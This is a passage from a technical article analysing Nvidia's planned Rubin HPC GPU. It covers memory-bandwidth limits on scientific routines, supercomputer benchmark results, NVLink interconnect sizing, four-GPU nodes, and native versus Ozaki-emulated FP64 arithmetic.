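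Nvidia rates Rubin at 33 teraflops of native FP64 and 19.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, so its slope meets the flat part at 33 ÷ 19.2, or about 1.7 operations per byte. A program has to do about 14 operations on every 8-byte number it moves before Rubin's FP64 circuits become the bottleneck. The heat-flow step does 0.56 operations per byte, so memory limits it to 19.2 × 0.56, or 10.8 teraflops, about a third of the peak. Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 matrices in FP64 takes more than 800 operations per byte, so memory hardly matters.

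Adding cores raises a chip's peak computing speed but doesn't increase its memory bandwidth, which is what limits the heat-flow step. If Nvidia gave Rubin 74% more cores and the same memory, the roofline limit for that step would still be 10.8 teraflops.

Idle cores are a much smaller problem for simulations that mostly multiply dense matrices, because their speed is limited by how fast the cores can calculate rather than how fast memory can supply data. Nvidia says many simulations in chemistry and materials science are of this kind.

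### A sparse matrix on today's Rubin

The heat-flow step can also be written as a sparse matrix multiplied by a vector, which is the list of cell temperatures. With r at 0.1, each cell's row holds 0.4 for the cell itself and 0.1 for each of its six neighbours. For the cell at 20 degrees with one hot neighbour, the six neighbours' temperatures add up to 200, so the new temperature is 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 28 degrees, as before.

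Each non-zero entry takes 8 bytes for its value and 4 for its column number, which tells the program which temperature to multiply it by. The program reads both, looks up the temperature, multiplies and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations for 12 bytes, an intensity of 0.17, and it limits Rubin to 3.2 teraflops, or 10% of its native FP64 peak. (With the 22 terabytes per second that Nvidia first promised, the limit would have been 3.7 teraflops, or 11%.)

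The matrix also increases memory use. Seven entries and two temperatures take 100 bytes per cell, compared with 16 in the original program, so Rubin could hold fewer than 3 billion cells instead of 18 billion. Engineers store a matrix for irregular problems such as the aircraft wing, but wouldn't for a block of equal cubes.

The calculation so far leaves out the traffic from reading temperatures, as if they were always in the GPU's cache, a fast memory on the die that keeps recently used data. On an irregular problem they often aren't. Nvidia's GPUs fetch data from main memory in blocks of 32 bytes, so reading one 8-byte temperature from a distant address brings in 24 bytes that the program may never use. If that happens at every entry, the program moves 44 bytes for two operations, and the limit falls to about 0.9 teraflops, less than 3% of the peak.

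Real programs usually fall between 0.9 and 3.2, because some of the unwanted bytes are needed later. Programmers can make this more likely by renumbering the cells so that neighbours in space are also close together in memory.

Delay is a separate problem from bandwidth. If a read takes 600 nanoseconds, a plausible time for a large GPU, Rubin needs reads totaling about 11.5 megabytes in progress at all times to sustain 19.2 terabytes per second. With 32-byte blocks, that is about 1,600 outstanding reads for each SM.

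An SM can hold at most 2,048 threads, so nearly four in five would have to be waiting for a read at any time. If each thread needs 128 registers, as complicated simulation code easily can, only 512 threads fit, and each would need about three reads in progress at once. That is hard with a sparse matrix, because a thread can't start reading a temperature until it has the column number. Many irregular programs therefore leave both the cores and part of the memory bandwidth idle.

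### Sparse matrices, stencils, sorting and reductions

The four routines that Nvidia wants to speed up all do little arithmetic per byte, but they don't all run into the same obstacle. These are the roofline limits on today's Rubin, with dense matrix multiplication for comparison:

| Routine | Operations per byte | Limit in teraflops | Share of native FP64 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix multiplication | more than 800 | 33 | 100% |
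| Heat-flow stencil | 0.56 | 10.8 | 33% |
| Sparse matrix × vector, temperatures in cache | 0.17 | 3.2 | 10% |
| Reduction (adding up a list) | 0.125 | 2.4 | 7% |
| Sparse matrix × vector, every temperature far away | 0.045 | 0.9 | 3% |
| Sorting | close to 0 | does not apply | does not apply |

**Sparse matrices** cause scattered reads, and their rows often vary in length. Suppose each thread in a warp handles one row, and 31 rows have seven entries while the last has 700. The warp is busy for 700 steps, but its threads do useful work in only 4% of the available slots. Some sparse routines also have to run in order. To solve certain equations, a program needs the first unknown before it can calculate the second, so having thousands of cores doesn't help.

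Stencils mostly read memory in order, so bandwidth is the main limit on their speed, and they depend heavily on reusing data inside the SM. Fetching all seven temperatures from HBM for every cell would move 64 bytes per cell instead of 16 and take four times as long. Even with shared memory, copying the one-cell border around each 32-cell region adds about 20% to the reads, unless the cache already holds those values.

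**Sorting** involves almost no arithmetic on fractional numbers, so a chip's teraflops don't indicate how fast it sorts. A common GPU method uses eight bits of each record's key at a time to place the record in one of 256 groups. For 64-bit keys it makes eight passes, each of which reads and writes every record. A billion keys take up 8 gigabytes, so sorting them moves at least 128 gigabytes, which takes Rubin about 7 milliseconds. The writes go to 256 different places, so programs first gather keys for the same group in shared memory, then write them out in longer runs.

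**Reductions** also read memory in order, and bandwidth limits their speed on long lists. With short lists, starting the program takes longer than reading the data. Rubin can read a million FP64 numbers in less than half a microsecond, but starting a program on a GPU typically takes several microseconds. Cores also run out of work towards the end, because they add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until only one core is needed for the last addition.

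Hardware for scattered reads would help most with irregular sparse matrices and somewhat with sorting. It would do little for stencils or long reductions, which already use nearly every byte they fetch.

### What the supercomputer rankings measure

Comparing two benchmarks shows how large the gap is on real machines. The TOP500 ranks computers by High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a huge, dense system of equations and spends most of its time multiplying matrices. High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG) solves a sparse system whose matrix has at most 27 non-zero entries in each row. It starts from a guess, then repeatedly measures the error and improves the guess. Each round includes several reductions and a multiplication of the sparse matrix by a vector.

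The top machine on the November 2026 TOP500 list is LineShine, in Shenzhen. It reached 2,198 petaflops (thousand trillion operations per second) on HPL and 22 on HPCG, so it was about a hundred times slower on the sparse problem (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). The American machine El Capitan had almost the same ratio, with scores of 1,809 and 17.4 (Ma, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, 2026).

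The LineShine supercomputer has no GPUs. According to Cozma's *TOP500 at ISC’26* (2026), each of its CPUs has 304 cores, a rated FP64 speed of 60.3 teraflops, and high-bandwidth memory in the same package. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts the machine's HPL score at about 80% of its theoretical peak. Its HPCG score is only 0.8% of that peak, so replacing GPUs with CPUs doesn't solve the problem of idle cores.

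A computer's HPL score is a poor predictor of its HPCG score. Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, also runs on CPUs with high-bandwidth memory. It has less than a quarter of El Capitan's HPL speed but 92% of its HPCG speed, according to TOP500's June ranking, *HPCG* (2026). Aurora, in the United States, is more than twice as fast as Fugaku on HPL but about a third as fast on HPCG.

For Nvidia's own GPUs, the best comparison comes from three machines that belong to Sakura Internet, a Japanese cloud company. One uses the H100, one the H200 and one the B200. The H200 is almost a controlled experiment, since Nvidia kept the H100's arithmetic circuits and gave them faster memory. The HPCG list of November 2025 has both scores for each machine. It gives the number of cores instead of the number of GPUs, but the totals fit servers with two CPUs and eight GPUs if each SM counts as one core. Dividing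 the scores by the resulting number of GPUs gives:

| GPU | GPUs in the run | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | HPL per GPU (teraflops) | HPCG per GPU (teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 784 | 3.35 | 43.3 | 0.51 |
| H200 | 440 | 4.8 | 43.9 | 0.70 |
| B200 | 384 | 8 | 34.0 | 0.99 |

From the H100 to the H200, memory bandwidth rose by 43%, HPCG speed by 39% and HPL speed by only 1%. The B200 was 23% slower than the H200 on HPL but 41% faster on HPCG. The three machines differ in size and networking, so small differences in speed mean little, but these differences are large and match the roofline model's predictions.

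The GPUs did 0.12 to 0.15 operations per byte of rated bandwidth, close to the 0.17 in the sparse matrix example. At the same rate, today's Rubin would reach 2.4 to 2.9 teraflops on HPCG. That would be more than twice the B200's speed, but over 90% of Rubin's FP64 peak would go unused.

The share of peak can be misleading, though. It was 1.0% for Sakura's H200 machine and 2.6% for the B200 machine, but the B200 machine was only 41% faster. The rest of the increase came from the B200's lower FP64 peak. A manufacturer can keep a chip's cores busier by giving it fewer of them, but that won't make a simulation finish sooner, so a higher share is useful only if total speed also rises.

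HPCG also leaves part of Nvidia's argument untested. Its matrix comes from a regular grid, so most of the values a program needs are near one another in memory, and a chip with excellent support for scattered reads might gain little on the benchmark. Sparse matrices from an aircraft wing or a power grid can be much harder for the hardware to process.

### How much can software do?

Some of the waiting is a software problem. Nvidia's cuDSS library solves sparse equations directly, without the repeated guesses used in HPCG. The *cuDSS* package page dates version 1.0 to 22 October 2026, and Nvidia (2026) followed with a technical post on 23 November, a week after announcing Rubin HPC. The post covers the same kind of work that Nvidia wants the new chip for, including structural mechanics, airflow, circuits and power grids.

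A direct solver first chooses an order for eliminating the unknowns. It then factorises the matrix, which means splitting it into two simpler ones, and uses these to calculate the answer. The order matters because eliminating an unknown creates new non-zero entries, and a bad order creates far more of them.

With a good order, the new entries form small dense blocks, which a GPU can multiply efficiently. The factorisation can therefore keep many cores busy even though the original matrix is almost empty. The final step reads each entry once and does about two operations with it, so it is memory-bound again.

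The first step may not use the GPU much. In early 2025, version 0.5 of cuDSS let several CPU threads share the work of choosing the order. In Nvidia's tests on matrices from a public collection, this made the phase, called analysis, 1.98 times as fast on average. The GPU's cores were idle because the CPU was slow, so more GPU cores or faster HBM would not have helped.

Direct solvers also run out of memory quickly. Halving the width of the cells in a three-dimensional grid produces eight times as many unknowns, but a well-ordered factorisation then needs about 16 times as much memory and 64 times as much arithmetic. For problems that don't fit on one GPU, Nvidia offers a hybrid mode that keeps part of the data in the CPU's memory. The link between the CPU and GPU then becomes the bottleneck, so the mode works best on Nvidia's CPU and GPU combinations, which have a faster link.

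### What "sparse data acceleration" could be

Since Nvidia hasn't explained the feature, what follows is inference from chips that already exist.

The most direct approach would be to add a gather unit. A program would give it a list of addresses, and the unit would fetch the values, pack them together and put them in shared memory while the threads did other work. The Japanese company NEC built vector processors that can gather up to 256 scattered values with one instruction, and weather services have used them for years. Google's TPU v4, an AI chip, has units called SparseCores that look up scattered entries in large tables. Google's engineers reported in 2023 that SparseCores sped up models that rely on such tables by five to seven times and used about 5% of the chip's area.

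Nvidia's GPUs have had part of this since the H100, which introduced a circuit called the Tensor Memory Accelerator. It copies blocks of data into shared memory so that the threads don't have to work out every address. On Blackwell it can also collect four separate rows of a table in one operation. WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* reports that Nvidia improved the circuit again for Rubin. A version that accepted long lists of single values would be a natural next step and would fit the name "sparse data acceleration" well.

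A gather unit would save instructions and help hide delays, but it would still waste bytes. HBM delivers data in bursts of 32 bytes, so the unit would have to fetch 32 bytes even when it needed only 8.

A larger cache would help, because the other 24 bytes could stay on the chip until the program needed them. If the cache could supply three out of four temperatures in the worst-case sparse example, the average traffic per entry would fall from 44 bytes to 20, and Rubin's limit would rise from 0.9 teraflops to 1.9. For years Nvidia has been enlarging the cache that all the SMs share, from 6 megabytes on the V100 to 40 on the A100 and 50 on the H100. But cache takes up space on the die that Nvidia also needs for more than 50,000 cores.

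Nvidia could also let each SM have more memory reads outstanding at once. The extra SMs would themselves raise the total, because each one adds room for more threads, which can issue more reads. An irregular program that uses only half of Rubin's bandwidth because of memory delays might therefore run faster on Rubin HPC even if the memory were no faster.

These ideas work well together, and Nvidia may use all of them. None would raise the sparse matrix example's 3.2-teraflop limit at today's bandwidth, because the program would still have to read 12 bytes for every entry.

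### Why AI sparsity doesn't help

The "sparsity" in Nvidia's AI specifications is the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four values are zero. Nvidia's tensor cores have supported it since the A100. The GPU stores the other two values and their positions, skips the zeros and can finish the multiplication in half the time. AI developers can create the pattern by setting the less important values in a neural network to zero, then training it a little more to recover its accuracy.

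Rubin extends the idea to attention, the step in which a language model computes how strongly each word relates to the others. According to ServeTheHome's account of Nvidia's slides from the 2026 Hot Chips conference, Rubin keeps only the words that matter most and runs the later parts of the step about twice as fast.

Neither method suits the metal block. Each row of its matrix has seven nonzero entries out of 18 billion, and a format that removes half of the values would still keep 9 billion. Small entries can't be deleted either, because each one represents contact between two cells, and without it no heat would flow between them. Nvidia's tensor cores also don't support the 2:4 pattern in FP64. The pattern mainly reduces arithmetic, and most sparse simulations already have more arithmetic capacity than they can use.

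### How much bandwidth do 50,000 cores need?

Nvidia's "balanced design" would need about 33 terabytes per second if it means keeping Rubin's ratio of memory bandwidth to cores. That ratio is unusually high by Nvidia's own standards:

| GPU | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Gigabytes per second per CUDA core |
|---|---|---|
| P100 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| V100 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| A100 (first version) | 1.56 | 0.22 |
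| H100 | 3.35 | 0.20 |
| B200 | 8 | 0.42 |
| Rubin | 19.2 | 0.67 |

The ratio barely changed between 2016 and 2022 but has more than tripled since. Language models, which also need fast memory, probably explain most of the increase, and scientists benefited from it without having a chip designed for them.

"Balanced" could therefore mean several different memory bandwidths. At the B200's ratio of bandwidth to cores, 50,000 cores would need 21 terabytes per second, hardly more than Rubin has now. If Nvidia's "3x" over Blackwell also applied to memory bandwidth, the chip would have 24 terabytes per second, 28% less per core than Rubin. To match Rubin's bandwidth per core, it would need at least 33 terabytes per second.

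To reach 33 terabytes per second, Nvidia would need more memory stacks, faster ones or both. Rubin has eight stacks that deliver 2.4 terabytes per second each. With eight stacks, Rubin HPC would need about 4.2 from each, twice the standard HBM4 rate. With twelve it would need 2.8, and with sixteen it would need 2.1, almost the same as the standard rate. Sixteen stacks would also need a very large package, like the one planned for the original Rubin Ultra. If Kampman is right about four dies, there would be more room around the edges for memory, which may be how Nvidia reaches the higher bandwidth.

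Nvidia could also have meant data movement inside the chip. Every SM has its own registers and shared memory, so adding SMs automatically adds that kind of capacity. The extra capacity would help stencils that reuse a lot of data, but a program that streams billions of numbers from HBM would still have to wait for them.

Even 33 terabytes per second wouldn't keep all the cores busy. In FP32, the heat-flow step does nine operations for every 8 bytes of data. At Rubin's clock speed, 50,000 cores could do at most about 146 teraflops of this work, and supplying their data would take 130 terabytes per second. At 33 terabytes per second, the step would run at about 37 teraflops, so the cores would still spend about three quarters of their time waiting, as they do on Rubin.

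The benefit would vary a lot between programs. With 33 terabytes per second of bandwidth and no other change, the heat-flow step and the sparse example would both run about 1.7 times as fast as on Rubin. If a bigger cache also supplied three out of four scattered values, the worst-case sparse example would run nearly four times as fast as on Rubin, but the heat-flow step would gain nothing more. The bigger cache alone, without the extra bandwidth, would double the sparse example's speed and leave the heat-flow step no faster.

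## How will the chips be connected?

When programmers split a simulation into regions across several Rubin HPC GPUs, the GPUs will exchange data from the edges of those regions over seventh-generation NVLink. Nvidia hasn't announced the link's speed, but it would have little effect on how fast many simulations run, because the edges hold so little of the data.

### How long an exchange takes

Suppose each GPU holds a cube of the metal block with 1,000 cells along each side and one 8-byte temperature per cell. In one step, the GPU reads a billion temperatures and writes a billion new ones. That is 16 gigabytes of memory traffic, which takes today's Rubin about 833 microseconds.

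Each of the cube's six faces has a million cells, or 8 megabytes. A GPU with neighbours on every side therefore sends 48 megabytes and receives the same amount. NVLink carries data in both directions at once, and Nvidia's figure of 3 terabytes per second for Rubin is the total for both. At 1.5 terabytes per second each way, the exchange takes 32 microseconds, about 4% of the time the memory traffic takes.

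With only 200 cells along each side, the memory traffic takes 6.7 microseconds and the exchange 1.3, or 19% as long. The smaller cube has 125 times fewer cells but only 25 times less surface. For this program, the general rule is:

exchange time ÷ memory time = 6 × (memory bandwidth ÷ NVLink bandwidth) ÷ cells along one side

Nvidia's original, higher figures for Rubin's memory and NVLink give almost the same results (3.7% and 18%).

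Storing more variables for each cell, such as pressure and wind, doesn't change the share much, because memory traffic grows along with the data exchanged. The share rises when a program updates each cell from more distant neighbours. Some seismic imaging programs use neighbours up to four cells away, so they have to send four layers instead of one. In the example with 1,000 cells a side, that would raise the share to about 15%.

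A well-written program can hide most of this time. It updates the cells at the edges first, then works on the interior while it sends them. If the exchange finishes before the interior does, a faster link saves almost no time.

### Small cubes and short delays

Engineers split a simulation's grid into smaller cubes, one per GPU, when they want an answer sooner. One Rubin would need at least 14 minutes to run a billion cells through a million steps. If 125 GPUs each took a cube with 200 cells on a side, the memory traffic for the same run would take under 7 seconds.

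Each message also involves a fixed delay, however short it is. If the delays add a plausible 3 microseconds per step and the program doesn't overlap communication with computation, the run takes about 11 seconds. Doubling NVLink's speed would cut that to 10.3 seconds, while halving the delays would cut it to 9.4. Nvidia hasn't said anything about delay in the new generation either.

The example also assumes that all 125 GPUs are in one NVLink group. The current limit is 72, according to Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 becomes the backbone of Rubin rack scale AI architecture*.

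### Which programs need a faster link?

The four routines that Nvidia wants to speed up with Rubin HPC use the link in very different ways. Stencils exchange edges, as in the example. Sparse matrix programs do something similar, but an irregular shape such as the aircraft wing is harder to cut into pieces with small edges. In a reduction, each GPU adds up its own numbers and sends a single total, so the link needs a short delay but not high bandwidth.

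Sorting is the exception. Suppose four GPUs each hold a billion 64-bit keys in random order, and the first GPU should end up with the lowest quarter, the second with the next quarter, and so on. About three quarters of the keys start on the wrong GPU, so each GPU has to send 6 gigabytes. That takes 4 milliseconds, on top of the roughly 7 milliseconds each GPU needs to sort a billion keys in its own memory. Doubling the speed of NVLink would save nearly a fifth of the total time.

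Some simulations also move most of their data between GPUs. The main model at ECMWF, the European weather centre, repeatedly converts its fields from a grid to a set of waves and back. Every wave depends on values from all around the globe, so each GPU has to exchange data with many others, not just its neighbours.

Large language models have the same need, which is the main reason NVLink has become so fast. In a mixture-of-experts model, each piece of text passes through a few sub-networks, called "experts", that may be on different GPUs, and the choice of experts changes from layer to layer. In its launch announcement for Rubin, which Signal Integrity Journal reprinted, Nvidia presents sixth-generation NVLink as providing the communication these models need.

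### What is known about NVLink 7

These are Nvidia's speeds for each generation so far, with both directions added together:

| Generation | GPU | NVLink per GPU (TB/s) | Memory bandwidth ÷ NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P100 | 0.16 | 4.6 |
| 2 | V100 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | A100 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | H100 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 5 | B200 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| 6 | Rubin | 3 (originally 3.6) | 6.4 |
| 7 | Rubin HPC | not announced | unknown |

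Memory has sped up more than NVLink since the A100, so exchanging edge data between GPUs now takes a larger, though still small, share of each simulation step.

TechSpot and Lilly give different speeds for the sixth generation because Nvidia lowered its figures. Its June 2026 datasheet lists preliminary speeds of 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU and 260 for a rack of 72. Its current specification page lists 3 and 216. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), the lower numbers are final, so Lilly's is right.

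Deutscher's 3.6 terabits per second would be only 0.45 terabytes per second. That happens to match the speed Nvidia now lists for Rubin's connection to the ordinary network outside the rack. Nvidia raised that listed speed slightly when it lowered the NVLink figure.

The figure of 1.8 terabytes per second is also easy to misread because it can refer to the speed of fifth-generation NVLink in both directions combined, the speed Nvidia originally promised for the sixth generation in each direction, or the speed of the separate link between a Vera CPU and its GPUs.

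There are only hints about the speed of seventh-generation NVLink. ServerNews cites earlier reports of 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, which would be 20% more than Rubin has. If Rubin HPC has 33 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, enough to match Rubin's bandwidth per core, NVLink would need about 5.2 terabytes per second to keep the same ratio to memory bandwidth as on Rubin. At 3.6 terabytes per second, the exchange with 1,000 cells a side would take 5.5% as long as the memory traffic, compared with 3.8% on Rubin. A program that does both at the same time would lose almost no time to the exchange.

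TechSpot points out that earlier roadmaps paired NVLink 7 with much larger groups of GPUs. The best-known plan was a Rubin Ultra rack called NVL576, which TweakTown's *NVIDIA shows off its next-gen Vera Rubin Superchip at GTC Washington* lists for 2027. The 576 referred to dies, with four in each package. Nvidia now counts each package as one GPU, so the rack would have had 144 GPUs, twice as many as today.

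When Nvidia presented that rack in March 2025, it gave a total NVLink speed of 1.5 petabytes per second, or about 10 terabytes per second for each package. That is nearly three times the figure ServerNews cites. Nvidia has reportedly dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra since then, so the old total is weak evidence of Rubin HPC's speed.

### Four GPUs in a node

A supercomputer is made up of nodes, each a set of processors that share a board or case and a single copy of the operating system. ServerNews, following Nvidia's description, reports that a Rubin HPC node contains two boards, each with one Vera CPU and two Rubin HPC GPUs. The node has four GPUs in total, with more than 200,000 CUDA cores between them.

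The name of Nvidia's image file includes "nvl4", and the layout matches the Vera Rubin NVL4 in Nvidia's June datasheet. Nvidia seems to be planning to put the new chip into a kind of node that it already sells. This is how today's NVL4 compares with the 72-GPU rack that Nvidia builds mainly for AI:

| Feature | NVL4 node | NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 4 | 72 |
| Vera CPUs | 2 | 36 |
| CUDA cores | 114,688 | about 2.06 million |
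| GPU memory | 1.15 TB | 20.7 TB |
| CPU memory | 1.5 TB | up to 54 TB |
| NVLink connection | bridge | switches |
| Outside network, per GPU, each way | 0.1 TB/s | 0.225 TB/s |

The NVL4's four GPUs communicate through a bridge, a fixed set of connections with no switch chips. If the bridge divides each GPU's links evenly among the other three, any two GPUs can exchange data at 0.5 terabytes per second each way. In an NVL72, the switches let a GPU send data at its full 1.5 terabytes per second to any of the other 71.

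Nvidia projects that an NVL4 will run airflow, blood-flow and seismic programs three to four times as fast as four of its Grace Hopper superchips, which each combine a CPU with an H100-generation GPU. Nvidia made that estimate before lowering Rubin's memory bandwidth. It also assumed a network four times as fast and 1,800 watts per GPU instead of 700, so performance per watt would be only about 1.2 to 1.6 times as high.

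### Why simulation centres often prefer small nodes

Supercomputers commonly have four accelerators per node. El Capitan does, as does JUPITER, Europe's largest supercomputer, and AMD also builds four-GPU nodes.

A simulation that uses a whole supercomputer has to send data over the ordinary network, whether the GPUs are connected in groups of four or groups of 72. Mission, a machine planned for Los Alamos National Laboratory, will have 2,160 Rubin GPUs, according to TechDefused's *Nvidia pushes agentic AI into supercomputing with Vera Rubin*. That would make 540 groups of four or 30 groups of 72.

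The metal block shows how much the larger groups would help. If the four GPUs of an NVL4 hold a two-by-two square of cubes, each cube has two neighbours inside the node and up to four outside. With 1,000 cells a side, exchanging the four outside faces takes 320 microseconds over the network, while exchanging the two inside faces takes at most 16 over NVLink. The network is the bottleneck, and a faster NVLink wouldn't change that. But the GPU spends 833 microseconds on memory traffic, so the program can complete the whole exchange during that time.

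In an NVL72, the cubes could form a block of three by four by six. Only a quarter of their faces would then need the network, compared with two thirds in the NVL4. The GPUs at the corners of the block would still have three outside neighbours each, and all the others would have to wait for them. With the rack's faster network connections, the exchange would take about 107 microseconds, a third of the NVL4's time. But if both programs overlap the exchange with the same 833 microseconds of work, they finish at the same time.

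The centre would have paid for the NVLink switches anyway. An NVL72 has nine trays of them and thousands of copper cables. Without switches, a rack can hold twice as many GPUs. When Nvidia announced the 144-GPU racks in June, it recommended the NVL4 for supercomputing because of its density, energy efficiency and "operational simplicity".

Small nodes also suit the way centres share their machines. Hundreds of researchers may use one supercomputer, and many run separate simulations that need only a few GPUs each, so a centre can give each job its own node. The compute trays in an NVL72 also hold four GPUs each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. A centre could divide that rack in a similar way, but most of the switches' capacity would then go unused.

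A faulty switch in a 72-GPU group can affect far more GPUs than a faulty bridge in a node of four, which is an argument for the smaller nodes. The argument is weaker because Nvidia designed its current rack so that technicians can replace a switch tray while the rest of the rack keeps running.

Large groups of GPUs are better when a job needs its answer quickly or has to move most of its data. With 200 cells a side, sending the four outside faces of a cube over the NVL4's network would take 12.8 microseconds, nearly twice as long as the memory traffic, so the program could no longer hide the transfer time. Small groups slow sorting even more. If 72 GPUs each held a billion keys, exchanging them would take about 5 milliseconds in an NVL72 and at least 75 milliseconds across 18 NVL4 nodes.

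That doesn't fit easily with Nvidia's plan to sell Rubin HPC for commercial data analysis as well, where sorting across many GPUs is routine. A company doing such work might well want a larger NVLink group, but Nvidia has so far described only the four-GPU node.

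## Will it be fast enough at double precision?

Nvidia hasn't given a native FP64 speed for Rubin HPC. If the chip keeps Rubin's FP64 speed per CUDA core, it will reach about 58 teraflops, compared with 33 for today's Rubin. If Nvidia returns to the higher speed per core of its older GPUs, the chip will reach about 113. How much native FP64 speed a laboratory needs depends on its programs, because some work well without FP64 and others can use emulated FP64.

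### Which calculations need FP64?

A calculation usually needs FP64 when its result depends on small differences between large numbers. Suppose a soft spring joins a steel block to a wall, and an engineer wants to know how far the block moves when a 10-newton force pulls it. The spring's stiffness is 2 newtons per millimetre and the block's is 100 million. The spring should stretch by 5 millimetres, while the block hardly deforms.

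A structural program writes this as two equations, where x is the movement of the block's near side and y the movement of its far side:

100,000,002 x − 100,000,000 y = 0

−100,000,000 x + 100,000,000 y = 10

Adding the equations gives 2x = 10, so x is 5. But near 100 million, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 8 apart, so the computer rounds 100,000,002 to 100,000,000, which removes the spring from the model. Adding the equations then gives 0 = 10, which has no solution. In FP64 the spacing is about 0.000000015, so the program gets the right answer.

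Chemists have a similar problem. A large molecule can have a total energy of around −10,000 hartrees (the usual unit), and chemists want the difference between two such totals to within about 0.0016 hartrees. FP32 numbers of that size are about 0.001 apart, so rounding the two totals could introduce more than half of the error they can accept. AMD (2026) also lists climate models, aircraft design and nuclear fusion among the applications that rely on FP64.

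Weather forecasting is a partial exception. ECMWF has run most of its forecast model in FP32 since 2021, because errors in the measurements that a forecast starts from are much larger than FP32 rounding errors. A climate model simulates decades, so small errors have more time to build up.

Many programs need FP64 for only some steps. Iterative refinement, a common method for solving equations, finds a rough answer in low precision, calculates the remaining error in FP64, and repeats until the error is small enough. It wouldn't work for the spring, because the low-precision equations have no solution to start from. Nvidia's *Tackling GPU Bottlenecks in Plane-Wave DFT with K-Point Batching and Mixed Precision* (2026) recommends mixing precisions in density functional theory, a standard way to calculate how electrons behave in a material. Researchers who train neural networks to replace these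 calculations need tens to hundreds of millions of them as examples, so the savings can be large.

### Nvidia's FP64 record

Nvidia's GPUs have two native FP64 speeds. Vector speed applies to ordinary arithmetic, such as the heat-flow step, and tensor speed applies to multiplying dense matrices on the tensor cores.

| GPU | Year | Vector FP64 (teraflops) | Tensor FP64 (teraflops) | Vector FP64 ÷ FP32 |
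|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 33.5 | 67 | 1/2 |
| B200 | 2024 | 40 | 40 | 1/2 |
| B300 | 2025 | about 1.3 | about 1.3 | about 1/60 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | no separate figure | about 1/4 |

The H100 and B200 figures come from The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*, which also gives 45 teraflops for the slightly faster Blackwells in GB200 superchips. Nvidia's datasheet has only one FP64 figure for the B300.

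In four years, FP64 vector speed has stayed almost the same and native FP64 matrix speed has halved. This made commercial sense for Nvidia because AI has little use for FP64, and an FP64 multiplier needs about five times the area of an FP32 one. A multiplier's area grows roughly with the square of the number of digits it handles.

Nvidia cut the B300's FP64 hardware so far that some programs that were memory-bound on older GPUs are now limited by arithmetic. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of a stencil almost identical to the heat-flow step. The B300's memory could supply data for about 4 teraflops of this work, but its FP64 circuits can do only 1.3.

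*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 50 of 131 routines would go from being limited by memory bandwidth to being limited by FP64 speed on Rubin. AMD engineers wrote the paper and measured the routines on their company's MI355X, which has far more FP64 throughput relative to its memory bandwidth than Rubin does. The estimate uses Rubin's original memory bandwidth, and the revised bandwidth would make the number of affected routines slightly smaller. On AMD's own AI chip, the MI455X, which has only 5 teraflops of FP64, the number would be about 100.

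In June 2026 Nvidia announced that a rack of up to 144 Rubins would deliver 5 petaflops of native FP64. That is consistent with 33 teraflops per GPU, since 144 × 33 teraflops is 4.75 petaflops, which rounds to 5. The figure can't include emulation, which would bring the rack to nearly 29 petaflops.

Some published comparisons mix native and emulated speeds. Digital Citizen's *AMD MI430X targets 200 TFLOPs of FP64 performance for future supercomputers* lists matrix speeds of 67 teraflops for Hopper, 150 for Blackwell and 200 for Rubin. Only the Hopper figure is native, so the list doesn't show steady progress, though it appears to.

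### How the Ozaki scheme works

Emulated FP64 mostly uses the Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues in Japan and Germany published in 2012. The scheme replaces one multiplication of high-precision numbers with many multiplications of numbers with fewer digits. Researchers adapted it to tensor cores in 2020 and later to INT8, an 8-bit integer format.

Suppose a chip can only multiply two-digit numbers, but a program needs 1,234 × 5,678. The software cuts each number into two slices, 12 and 34 for the first and 56 and 78 for the second. It multiplies every slice of one number by every slice of the other, then puts back the zeros:

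| Slices | Product | With its zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 56 | 672 | 6,720,000 |
| 12 × 78 | 936 | 93,600 |
| 34 × 56 | 1,904 | 190,400 |
| 34 × 78 | 2,652 | 2,652 |

The last column adds up to 7,006,652, which is exactly right.

A GPU does the same with whole matrices:

1. It scales each row of the first matrix and each column of the second so that all the entries in that row or column share one unit and can be treated as whole numbers.
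2. It cuts every entry into slices. All the leading slices form one matrix, all the next slices form another, and so on.
3. The tensor cores multiply these matrices of slices.
4. The software gives each result its proper weight, adds the results and converts the total back to FP64.

The tensor cores make no rounding errors in the third step because they add the products as 32-bit whole numbers. Each product of two INT8 numbers is at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total has room for about 131,000 products. Rounding happens only where the software discards digits at the start or end of the calculation.

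The number of multiplications grows quickly with the number of slices. With s slices per number, there are s × s, but programs can skip most of the products that fall beyond the last digit they want to keep, which leaves about s × (s + 1) ÷ 2.

| Slices per number | All products | After skipping the smallest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 7 | 49 | 28 |
| 8 | 64 | 36 |

An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits. Under a rule quoted in the forum thread *Nvidia and fp64?*, the number of slices needed is that count plus one for the sign, divided by eight and rounded up, which gives seven. Świrydowicz and colleagues say that matrices whose entries vary widely in size need seven or eight. Emulation therefore takes at least 28 matrix multiplications instead of one. It can still be faster, because Nvidia rates the B200 at 4,500 trillion INT8 operations per second, more than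 a hundred times its native FP64 speed.

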